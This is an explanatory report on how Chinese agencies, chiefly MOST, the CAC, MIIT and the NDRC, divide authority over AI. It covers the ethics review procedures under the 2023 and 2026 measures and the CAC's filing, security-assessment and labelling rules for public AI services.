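# China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Division of AI Governance Among Chinese Agencies

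## The agencies that govern AI and how to tell which one leads

China has no single AI regulator and no general AI statute. Several agencies have authority over artificial intelligence, including the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which plans and funds scientific research and coordinates the supervision of research ethics nationally. Developers deal with different agencies at different stages. Their work is subject to ethics review during research, and to the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and data regulator, once the public can use the product. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI, many technical standards and, since 2026, AI ethics review. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, reportedly coordinates AI policy among these agencies.

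### What each body can issue and enforce

Laws come from the National People's Congress, the legislature. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue administrative regulations without the legislature's approval, but its main documents on AI have been strategies. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) compares these to wish lists, which set goals and leave the ministries to work out how to meet them. Almost all of China's AI regulations come from one level down, from the ministries, the CAC and the NDRC, according to *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the bureaucracy by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

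A text from this level is usually a departmental rule. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services (2022)* classifies the rules on recommendation algorithms this way. A departmental rule binds companies, but higher law overrides it. If a law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty for a violation, that penalty applies, and the rule's own fines apply only where no such penalty exists.

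The CAC leads in writing and enforcing the binding AI rules. It dates from 2014 and originally dealt with online content. It is both a government agency and the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. It can warn and fine companies, and it runs the algorithm registry, a database in which providers of certain public-facing algorithms must file information. In 2018, before it had AI rules to enforce, it ordered app stores to block downloads of the news app Toutiao for three weeks. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) recounts the episode in detail.

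MIIT co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, often through subordinate bodies such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank that tests and certifies AI systems. The NDRC has influence over funding, computing infrastructure and data, and it leads the AI+ plan, the State Council's 2025 programme for spreading AI through the economy. MOST funds major national research projects, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe it as the main government body for regulating AI research and development. The Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, the competition authority, enforce AI rules within their own areas.

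### Reading a rule for its lead department

One ministry usually leads in each area, although the exact limits of each agency's power are often hard to draw, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek concede. Five questions normally identify the lead ministry. The answers below come from the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, as translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022).

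- Who signs first? The CAC. The order of promulgation also records that the CAC adopted the rules at its own meeting and that the other signatories agreed to them.
- Who co-signs? MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. Article 3 gives the CAC "overall coordination" and lets the others supervise within their own duties. It names agencies by function, so a reader has to know that the "cybersecurity and informatization department" is the CAC and that "telecommunications" means MIIT.
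- Who interprets the text? The CAC, together with the same co-signatories.
- Who holds the register? The CAC and its local offices, which accept or refuse each filing.
- Who punishes? All four agencies can warn and fine, each within its own duties. The power to cancel a registration belongs to the CAC and its provincial offices.

When agencies issue a joint notice, its serial number helps identify which one leads. Nine agencies issued guidance on algorithms in September 2021 under a CAC number, which DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) reproduces. The 2023 Ethics Measures, which cover all sensitive research, were issued under a MOST number in *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), a notice that bears the ministry's Chinese name, 科技部.

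| Date | Document | First signatory | Co-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Guidance on algorithms | CAC | Party publicity department, Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security, Culture, market regulator, broadcasting regulator |
| December 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms | CAC | MIIT, Public Security, market regulator |
| November 2022 | Rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | CAC | MIIT, Public Security |
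| July 2023 | Measures on generative AI | CAC | NDRC, Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security, broadcasting regulator |
| September 2023 | 2023 Ethics Measures | MOST | Education, MIIT, Agriculture, health commission, and five academies and other bodies |
| April 2026 | 2026 AI Ethics Measures | MIIT | Nine departments, including MOST |
| April 2026 | Rules on human-like AI services | CAC | NDRC, MIIT, Public Security, market regulator |

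*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the order of signatures as a partial measure of influence, one that affects budgets and careers. The first signatory is the lead agency, but the order of the others is weaker evidence. When the same ministries sign several documents, they appear in the same order (Education, MOST, MIIT, Public Security) unless one of them leads, which looks more like protocol than a ranking in AI policy. Whether an agency signed at all is more informative. The NDRC signed neither the 2021 nor the 2022 rules, but it signed the CAC's measures on generative AI in 2023 and its rules on human-like services in 2026. MOST signed the 2023 measures but was absent again in 2026.

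An agency's signature on a regulation is also weak evidence of how much work it will do. The generative AI measures, 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), list science and technology departments among those that supervise such services. But providers register through the CAC's existing system, and whichever department has authority under the relevant law imposes penalties.

### How the CAC drafts a rule and gathers co-signatories

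The CAC has long experience with online content but much less technical expertise in AI, so it relies on outside experts. According to Sheehan, one of its dozen or more bureaus takes charge of a draft and may consult over a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies, some of whom write parts of the text. The draft circulates among the CAC's other bureaus, then among the relevant ministries. The CAC publishes it for comment, often under its name alone, then revises it and sends it to the ministries again. Agencies with a stake in the subject may then sign the final version, which means more agencies enforce the rule.

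Agencies that co-sign a regulation may want something in return. The market regulator did not issue the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, but it signed the final text that December. By then the text had gained an article against using algorithms for monopolistic practices, which Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for.

The rules on human-like AI services took the same route. In December 2025 the CAC alone published a draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) and asked for comments by 25 January. Letters were to go to its network management technology bureau, which by Sheehan's rule of thumb was probably the drafter. Five agencies issued the final version in April 2026, and a Japanese law firm's translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (シティユーワ法律事務所, 2026), preserves the order in which they were listed. The rules took effect on 15 July, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like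 AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). The draft had cited the Science and Technology Progress Law among its legal bases, as the 2023 generative AI measures do. The opening article of the final text no longer names that law, which is at least consistent with MOST's absence from the issuers.

### MOST's early lead

In 2017 MOST was central to AI policy. That July the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and included a rough timetable for regulation. Sheehan thinks MOST was probably the plan's lead author and is certain that it led the implementation. According to Singer and Sheehan, until early 2020 MOST coordinated the work, set up advisory committees and directed money to research, while the CAC had a marginal role.

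MOST set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee in 2019 to work on ethics, and filled it with its own officials and experts from government-affiliated think tanks. In June 2019 the committee published eight governance principles, including safety and controllability, respect for privacy, and "agile governance", meaning rules that adapt as the technology changes. The committee's ethical norms, published in September 2021, added that humans should keep control of AI systems and bear ultimate responsibility for them.

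Texts like these are soft law, which sets out how people ought to behave but lacks a regulator's power to compel them. Most of the five questions have no answer for the 2021 norms. An expert committee with no power to fine anyone issued them. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, called MOST's approach the lightest of three then competing in the bureaucracy, because it relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He thought it was out of step with a government that was becoming more hands-on.

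Soft law can still become binding when another agency adopts it. In July 2021, MOST called for companies and laboratories to set up internal ethics committees. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, finished that December without MOST's signature, require providers to have a system for technology ethics review. Some of the committee's language also reappeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 statement of principles for other countries.

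### Sheehan's forecast of July 2023

In *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) explains how an idea gets from a committee or a newspaper into a binding rule. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The top layer is real-world roots, the economic, social and technological changes that create a need for policy. The second is Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology, which define what counts as a problem and which answers are unacceptable. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks argue over solutions. In the last, the party and state bureaucracies turn some of those solutions into rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan found most of the activity in the lower two.

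The rules on recommendation algorithms are an example of the funnel. In September 2020 a magazine exposé, drawing on years of work by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery algorithms pushed riders to run red lights. The public was furious, and less than a year later the CAC's draft rules included a provision protecting workers whose schedules are set by algorithms. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the exposé was the reason.

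Within the bureaucracy, Sheehan judged the CAC the clear leader, though he doubted that it could keep that position once regulation moved beyond online content. MOST had played a smaller role in the targeted rules and had not signed those on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. He thought MOST might become more prominent again because regulators were turning to the underlying technology, including how developers train models, and because a government reorganisation had just brought the ministry closer to the party leadership.

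For a few months the forecast seemed accurate. The order issuing the generative AI measures is dated 10 July 2023, the same day as Sheehan's study, and MOST's minister signed it. The 2023 Ethics Measures followed in September, with MOST as the lead agency.

### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023, the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2023) created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that decides national science strategy, major research projects and the layout of national laboratories. The restructured Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) became the commission's executive office.

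The plan also made the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which CSET calls a "Commission", an academic and professional expert committee under the new party commission. It had been a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council.

MOST gave up many functions in exchange. The party newspaper, the People's Daily (人民日报), published the official list of changes as *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). Planning for high-tech industry and oversight of science parks and technology markets went to MIIT. Rural science went to the agriculture ministry, the recruitment of foreign experts to the labour ministry, and science policy for social development to several departments, including the NDRC. Four centres under MOST also moved, two of them to the National Natural Science Foundation, which MOST continues to manage. The ministry kept basic research, national laboratories, major national projects,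 research integrity, international cooperation, and the supervision and evaluation of science.

CSET's summary describes the ministry as weakened. Asia Society, in *Beijing’s Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*, expected it to become leaner but more powerful, with a focus on research and development. For AI governance, CSET's description has held up better, because the transfer to MIIT covered the stage at which research becomes an industry. However, the list of transferred functions does not mention ethics review, so the reorganisation alone cannot explain why MIIT later took the lead in that area.

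### MOST as adviser, and the NDRC's unpublished role

By 2026 Sheehan had revised his view. His guide describes MOST as a body that funds major national projects and advises the top leadership on science through the party commission. He calls its role in domestic AI regulation "largely indirect". People in China told him that the ministry is meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House office that advises the US president on science. He is unsure how far the comparison goes, since MOST is more involved in allocating money.

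The ethics rules are Sheehan's best evidence. MOST led the early push for mandatory ethics review, and MIIT then led the final regulation. Sheehan dates that regulation, the 2026 AI Ethics Measures, to 2025, but it came out in April 2026, according to a law firm's analysis, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). His judgement is harder to reconcile with Qiao-Franco and van Beek's description of MOST as the main regulator of AI research. The two are compatible if "regulation" means the CAC's binding rules on products, which MOST rarely signs.

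Advice to the leadership may still be very influential, but outsiders can't easily see it. Sheehan warns that the bureaucracy's internal politics are hard to understand from abroad and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

That warning applies especially to the NDRC. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but nobody has published that mandate. He has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but he could not confirm it, and he does not know how well the coordination works. The NDRC's signature on the CAC's rules since 2023 supports this account but does not prove it. The NDRC's job of coordinating the AI+ plan is public. Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action* reports that an NDRC official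 promised closer coordination to prevent "disorderly competition". The AI+ role is a mandate to promote AI and gives the NDRC no register of its own, so a company launching a chatbot that falls under the registration rules still files with the CAC.

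## Getting an AI research project through ethics review

AI research that could harm people or disturb public order needs ethical approval before it begins. An ethics committee inside the university, institute or company running the project normally gives this approval. The 2023 Ethics Measures set out the general procedure, and the 2026 AI Ethics Measures adapt it to AI.

### How the duty arose

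On 28 July 2021 MOST's supervision department published a draft policy on science ethics, available in English as CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The draft called for reviews of research that could endanger life, social stability, privacy or the environment. In March 2022 the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version, the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (the 2022 Opinions). It closely resembles MOST's draft but carries the authority of the party leadership.

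The 2023 Ethics Measures added a procedure to the policy set by the 2022 Opinions. MOST and nine other bodies completed the measures on 7 September 2023, published them on 8 October and brought them into force on 1 December. Article 4 of the measures, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), requires organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if their research touches on sensitive areas.

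MIIT published a draft of the AI version on 7 August 2025. Ten departments adopted the final text on 20 March 2026, and MIIT released it on 3 April, the date of Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The measures formally took effect on 20 March, the day of issue, two weeks before the public announcement.

The final text is mostly stricter than the draft, which is available in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft required a committee only where an organisation had "the necessary prerequisites". The final text dropped that condition and made privacy a separate review criterion. It is looser in one respect, because it mentions only the technology's expected application, whereas the draft also called on applicants to assess the risks of misuse and abuse.

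### The review, step by step

The 2026 AI Ethics Measures apply to AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They also apply where another law or national rule requires an AI ethics review. The organisation makes the first assessment of whether a project is covered, using a method its own committee has drawn up.

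The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee. Under the 2023 Ethics Measures, a committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years. The 2026 rules add that the committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee can't adequately review the project, the organisation commissions a service centre. Researchers with no employer must also use one. Provinces and central ministries can set up these centres.

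**Application papers.** The official Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), asks for three things:

- a project plan covering the purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, planned products and intended users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies
- a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

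If papers are missing, the reviewers must list all of them at once.

**Review criteria.** Reviewers concentrate on six areas:

- Human well-being: does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks?
- Fairness: are the choice of training data and the design of the system reasonable, and do they guard against bias, discrimination and the exploitation of people by algorithms?
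- Controllability: can the system cope with extreme conditions, and can users guide it and intervene?
- Transparency: do the developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and have they tried to make it explainable?
- Accountability: do logs allow someone to trace what happened at each stage, and are the staff qualified?
- Privacy: do the developers protect private data from collection through to use?

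Under the general route, at least five members must attend the meeting, and they must represent the different kinds of expertise. Outside advisers can speak but not vote. The 2026 text sets no voting threshold, so presumably the 2023 rule applies and two-thirds of those present must agree.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for revision and a second review, or refuse it. In complex cases it can extend the deadline but must state the new one. Under the Chinese text, a project sent back for revision is not approved until the committee has reviewed it again. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates this outcome into English as "approval after modification", which obscures the need for a second review.

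An applicant who disagrees with a decision has 3 working days to appeal to the body that made it. If that body finds the grounds sufficient, it must decide again within 7 working days.

Under the simplified route, two or more committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of everyday life. They can also handle small changes to an approved plan and routine follow-up reviews. The case goes to a full meeting if a reviewer gives a negative opinion or raises a doubt, or if the reviewers disagree.

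In a public emergency, the review should normally take no more than 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-examination, the committee should normally finish its part within 36 hours. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

After approving a project, the committee normally reviews it again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work if the risks change.

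### Expert re-examination

Three kinds of AI development need a second review, organised by government:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings that involve safety or health risks.

These are the last three of the seven items annexed to the 2023 Ethics Measures, almost unchanged in substance. The other four, which remain on MOST's list, concern new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to human reproductive cells, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness. A hospital testing an implant that uses AI may therefore have to check both lists.

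The organisation applies for re-examination after its committee or service centre has given preliminary approval. State-owned companies under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, as do universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies. All others apply to the department that their provincial government has put in charge of AI ethics.

The ministry or province then forms a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the committee that conducted the first review. The panel checks whether the preliminary opinion follows the rules and assesses the risks reasonably. Two-thirds of the panel must agree on its answer, which the applicant should receive within another 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

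These projects normally have follow-up reviews at least every six months. A major change in the risks requires a new review and re-examination. Under Article 26, some projects can be exempt from re-examination if another registration or approval system already checks their ethics.

### Example: a headset that changes the wearer's mood

A laboratory at a university directly under the Ministry of Education wants to build a headset that reads brain signals through the scalp. An AI companion would use the signals to adjust its voice and calm the wearer. The project appears to fall under the first item on the list, although the measures do not define a "strong" effect on emotions. The item on brain implants does not apply because the headset is worn outside the body.

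The laboratory will test the headset on volunteers. The 2026 criteria do not mention informed consent, but the 2023 rules do, and the 2023 rules apply to anything the AI rules do not cover. The laboratory should therefore include consent forms in its application.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | The university's committee accepts the application | 2026, Article 13 |
| 7 April | Normal deadline for the preliminary decision | 2026, Article 16 |
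| 12 April | The ministry receives the request for re-examination | 2026, Article 22 |
| 12 May | Deadline for the panel's opinion | 2026, Article 23 |
| 17 May | The committee gives final approval (the rules set no deadline for this step) | 2026, Article 24 |
| 16 June | Deadline for registering the project | 2023, Article 44 |
| 17 November | Normal deadline for the first follow-up review | 2026, Article 25 |
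| 31 March 2028 | The university's reports for 2027 are due | 2023, Article 45 |

Approval takes ten weeks, and the project can't begin during that time. If the committee refused the project on 7 April, the laboratory would have until 12 April to appeal. If the laboratory later decided to test the headset on teenagers, the committee would have to consider whether the risks had changed enough to restart the whole process.

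The measures refer only to the "relevant" department, so the choice of ministry involves some interpretation. For this university, it is most likely the Ministry of Education. A university that belongs to MIIT would probably apply to MIIT.

### How MOST and MIIT divide the work

The usual signs of a lead department are split between MIIT and MOST. MIIT signed the 2026 AI Ethics Measures first and leads on interpreting them (Article 36). MOST is fourth in the list of signatories in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, published by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. But organisations register their committees and listed projects on the national ethics registration platform (Article 30), which the 2023 Ethics Measures made MOST responsible for building.

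Under Article 29, MOST coordinates and guides science ethics supervision nationwide, while MIIT, together with other departments, is responsible for AI ethics governance. The two ministries jointly publish the re-examination list (Article 21). Other ministries and the provinces supervise reviews in their own sectors and regions, so many laboratories will not deal directly with either MOST or MIIT.

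MIIT has arguably displaced MOST. In 2023, MOST alone published the list and interpreted the rules. For AI, it now shares responsibility for the list with MIIT, and MIIT leads on interpretation. The 2023 rules also let a ministry's special provisions for its own field prevail if they are consistent with the spirit of the general rules, so MIIT's version probably applies where the two texts differ on AI.

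However, MIIT's rules depend on MOST's 2023 Ethics Measures. They cite those measures as part of their legal basis and rely on them for the make-up of committees, the work of expert panels, registration, and anything else the AI rules don't cover. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), by MIIT's science and technology department, describes the 2023 measures as the general rules for all fields and MIIT's as a refinement for AI. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), calls the new measures an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework.

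The second reading fits the text better. MOST also had less authority to lose than the change of lead department suggests, because the 2023 rules already left re-examination to the provinces and industry ministries. It gave up sole control over the AI list and over interpretation but kept the general framework. Any change it makes there to committees or expert panels would also affect AI projects. MIIT is now the main agency for developers' questions about what the AI list means.

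### Practice since April 2026

MIIT moved quickly to put the rules into practice. In May 2026, it announced a pilot programme in provinces that host national pilot zones for the AI industry, as Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported. Each province was to nominate one or two cities, and the programme was to run from 1 June to 30 November.

SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that provinces were to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects and use the results to help update the re-examination list. The programme as a whole was to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. MIIT planned to check progress every month and offer the best performers publicity, funding and favourable policies. These rewards give cities a reason to complete reviews, but not necessarily to refuse projects.

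成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) reports that MIIT announced trials of AI ethics review and services in several cities at a press conference on 26 August, where vice-minister Xin Guobin discussed AI. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was preparing a service centre to review projects and advise companies.

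MOST has continued to issue ethics guidance for particular fields of research. On 27 August 2026 it published guidelines on AI in medical imaging, written by the medical ethics subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. They cover research from basic algorithms to clinical testing. 刘垠 (2026) reports in *科技部最新发布，规范AI医学影像研究* that researchers must not pass off synthetic data as real patient data, or use it to exaggerate a model's performance or avoid ethics review. Ethics committees should also watch for a decline in a model's performance after hospitals start using it.

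The guidelines are more specific than the six criteria in MIIT's rules. For example, developers should test whether an algorithm's results are reproducible across different machines, hospitals and patient groups, according to a second article by the same reporter, *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步* (2026). A committee reviewing a scan-reading model would find more practical help in the guidelines than in the AI measures. But the guidelines are soft law, like the AI principles of 2019.

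### Where reviews can fail

Some committees may lack the necessary skills. In explaining its measures, MIIT acknowledges that AI companies have too few technical methods and governance tools for ethics work, and that standards are incomplete. Service centres are meant to help, but an organisation that already has a committee must recognise that the committee isn't competent before turning to one. The criteria also don't specify how much bias or risk is too much. *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026) reports that at the founding of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics in November 2026, the governance scholar Jiang Xiaojuan argued that ethical principles are hard to apply because they lack concrete measures. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society, according to Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), and its planned work includes ethics standards and training.

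Self-review is a more basic weakness. The organisation that wants the project to go ahead also pays for the committee and provides its staff. The committee decides whether a project belongs on the re-examination list, and if it wrongly decides that a project does not, no outside panel sees it. The rules do require committees to work independently, include outside members and manage conflicts of interest. Service centres have a similar problem because the organisations they review are also their clients. The final 2026 text bars a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, a safeguard missing from the draft.

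The AI measures also have no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, whereas the draft named only the scientific progress law. If a laboratory skips its review but handles its data lawfully, the first three laws may offer little basis for punishment. The 2023 Ethics Measures list violations, such as forging an approval or starting a listed project without re-examination, but also leave the penalties to other laws.

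Both the official explanation of the measures and the launch reports on the pilot describe procedures and targets. They give no figures for refusals, suspensions or penalties, so they can't show how strict the reviews are in practice.

Government-funded projects face a further check under Article 51 of the 2023 rules, under which the body that manages a project organises the investigation of any ethics violation. MOST therefore has a direct role in enforcement for the national projects it manages, even when the research concerns AI.

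## Releasing a product under the Cyberspace Administration's rules

A company that offers an AI service to the public in mainland China deals mainly with the CAC. It must work out whether the filing rules cover its service, file its algorithm, assess its own security and label what the service generates. Generative AI services need a further filing. Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts research and internal use that never reaches the public, although such work may still need an ethics review.

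### Which services have to file

The filing and security assessment requirements both depend on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The CAC's AI rules don't define the phrase, so lawyers borrow a definition from 2018 rules on security assessments, which the CAC issued with the Ministry of Public Security. That definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming, mini-programs and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people to do something specific.

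Lawyers read the test broadly. 王渝伟 and 杨欣如 of the law firm Guantao advise in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that any company providing information services to the public may fall within it. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) of Han Kun think a service may qualify if its users are an open, unspecified group, or if people can comment or post on it.

The rules may still cover a company that sells only to businesses. Han Kun's lawyers expect them to cover a customer service bot if the client's own customers use it. They may also cover a test version with many users, or a product that only wraps another company's model.

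### Recommendation algorithms and the registry

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They apply to algorithms that generate, personalise, rank, search or filter content, or make scheduling decisions, such as which rider delivers a meal. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations and must not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

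A provider that meets the public opinion test must file within ten working days of starting the service. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main papers:

- a letter of commitment
- a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security
- a self-assessment report on the algorithm's security
- the text that the CAC will publish.

The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise, it must refuse the filing and explain why. Han Kun's lawyers found in 2023 that the process usually took two to three months because companies often had to correct their documents. The provider must display its filing number prominently and report any change to the filed information within 10 working days.

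The authorities first warn a provider that fails to file and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and fine the provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan.

### Deep synthesis and the app stores

The rules on deep synthesis took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover AI-generated and AI-edited text, speech, images, video and virtual scenes, so they apply to chatbots. They extend the filing duty to "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology to a provider. Providers must verify users' identities before letting them publish, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs.

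App stores must check an app's filing and security assessment and can refuse to list the app, which makes the ten-day period after launch much less useful for apps. Han Kun's lawyers report that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China and referred them to the deep synthesis rules. For a small developer, removal from the store could easily cost more than the fine.

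### Generative AI: a second filing and security tests

The generative AI measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to use lawfully sourced training data, write clear rules for the people who annotate it, and take steps against discrimination. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for example by further training.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, providers also file the model separately. According to the Guangzhou guide, the provincial CAC office forwards this application to the national CAC, which publishes the filing number. A service that calls an already filed model, for example through an API, goes through registration instead.

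The main reference for testing was a technical document of February 2024, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee. 贾开, a governance scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that the document covers the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. It isn't binding, so its effect depends on how regulators and companies use it.

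The term "security assessment" can refer to any of three agencies' reviews. When Han Kun's lawyers examined the system in 2023, companies submitted reports under the 2018 rules through a police platform. The CAC expected a detailed assessment of its own, and MIIT had another for telecoms companies' new services. The lawyers couldn't tell whether the agencies would merge the three. A company should therefore ask its provincial CAC office, the police and the telecoms regulator which reports they expect.

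### Labelling generated content

The deep synthesis rules already required a conspicuous label on chatbot text, cloned voices, altered faces and similar content that might mislead the public. The more detailed labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require providers to add a visible or audible notice and put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a content number. Platforms that distribute apps must check whether an app generates content and whether it has the necessary labels, according to 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026) of Han Kun in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

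Compliance is incomplete. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, an October 2026 article in the prosecutors' newspaper 检察日报, reported that many AI-generated items in short videos, illustrated posts and livestreams still had no label. It also cited a university survey that measured public wariness rather than compliance and found users nearly 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin after the policy began.

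### What changed in 2026

The rules on human-like AI services add a security assessment for AI companions, virtual partners and similar products that offer continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools or work assistants. The provider must send the assessment report to the provincial CAC office when it launches the service or adds human-like features. It must do so again if new technology significantly changes the service, or if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Possible risks to national security or the public interest also trigger an assessment.

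Providers must check users' ages and can't offer virtual intimate relationships to minors. If a user clearly threatens suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

In April 2026 the authorities also published draft rules on digital humans, such as virtual presenters. Under the draft, the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen throughout, and a provider would have to delete a digital human if the real person behind it withdrew consent.

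### When MOST signs

Of the CAC's first three sets of AI rules, MOST signed only the generative AI measures. It did not sign the labelling measures, which the CAC issued in March 2025 with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator. The notice, translated as China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has a CAC serial number and is addressed to the issuing agencies' local offices, but not to any science departments. MOST did not sign the 2026 rules on human-like services either, so it has signed one of the five sets.

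The exception is the set of rules that deals most directly with research and development. It includes articles on training data, data annotation and support for domestic algorithms and chips. The final version cites the Science and Technology Progress Law, which the April 2023 draft did not, according to a comparison by Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun. MOST seems to sign the CAC's rules when they regulate how companies build models, but not when they cover content or users.

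However, one case is weak evidence of a general pattern. The NDRC and the Ministry of Education also signed for the first time in 2023, so the leadership may have wanted broad support for rules on a prominent new technology.

### The overlap with ethics review and the Article 26 waiver

Ethics review and CAC filing overlap most for systems that influence public opinion. The re-examination list includes systems able to mobilise public opinion and steer social attitudes. This item is close to the registry's test but probably narrower, because the Chinese text joins the two abilities with "and" (和), while the registry's test uses "or" (或者). A shopping app with a comment section, for example, might have to file even if it cannot steer social attitudes. Another difference is that the list applies to development, while the registry applies to services.

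Article 26 of the 2026 AI Ethics Measures is meant to reduce the duplication. Expert re-examination may be dropped if the activity is subject to a registration, filing or approval system in an area such as deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if that system makes ethics compliance a condition of approval or part of what it regulates. The first review is still required. In its explanation of the measures, MIIT presents the waiver as a way to lighten the burden on companies.

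Whether CAC filing meets the second condition is debatable. Article 7 of both the recommendation rules and the deep synthesis rules requires providers to have a system for technology ethics review, so ethics is arguably part of what the CAC regulates. It is harder to call ethics a condition of approval, because under the recommendation rules the CAC must accept any filing with complete documents.

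In 2026, Han Kun's lawyers read the waiver narrowly, as helping a company that has already completed a filing that included ethics review. The article refers only to activities "subject to" such measures, which could include a project that has not yet filed, and it doesn't name anyone to decide which reading applies. The CAC is one of the ten departments that issued the measures, according to SESEC, so it has at least agreed to the waiver in principle.

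### Does the CAC require proof of ethics review?

Under Article 24 of the recommendation rules, a provider files its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. An ethics approval is not on this list, nor is it one of the four main documents in the Guangzhou guide. These texts don't support Geopolitechs' statement that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm.

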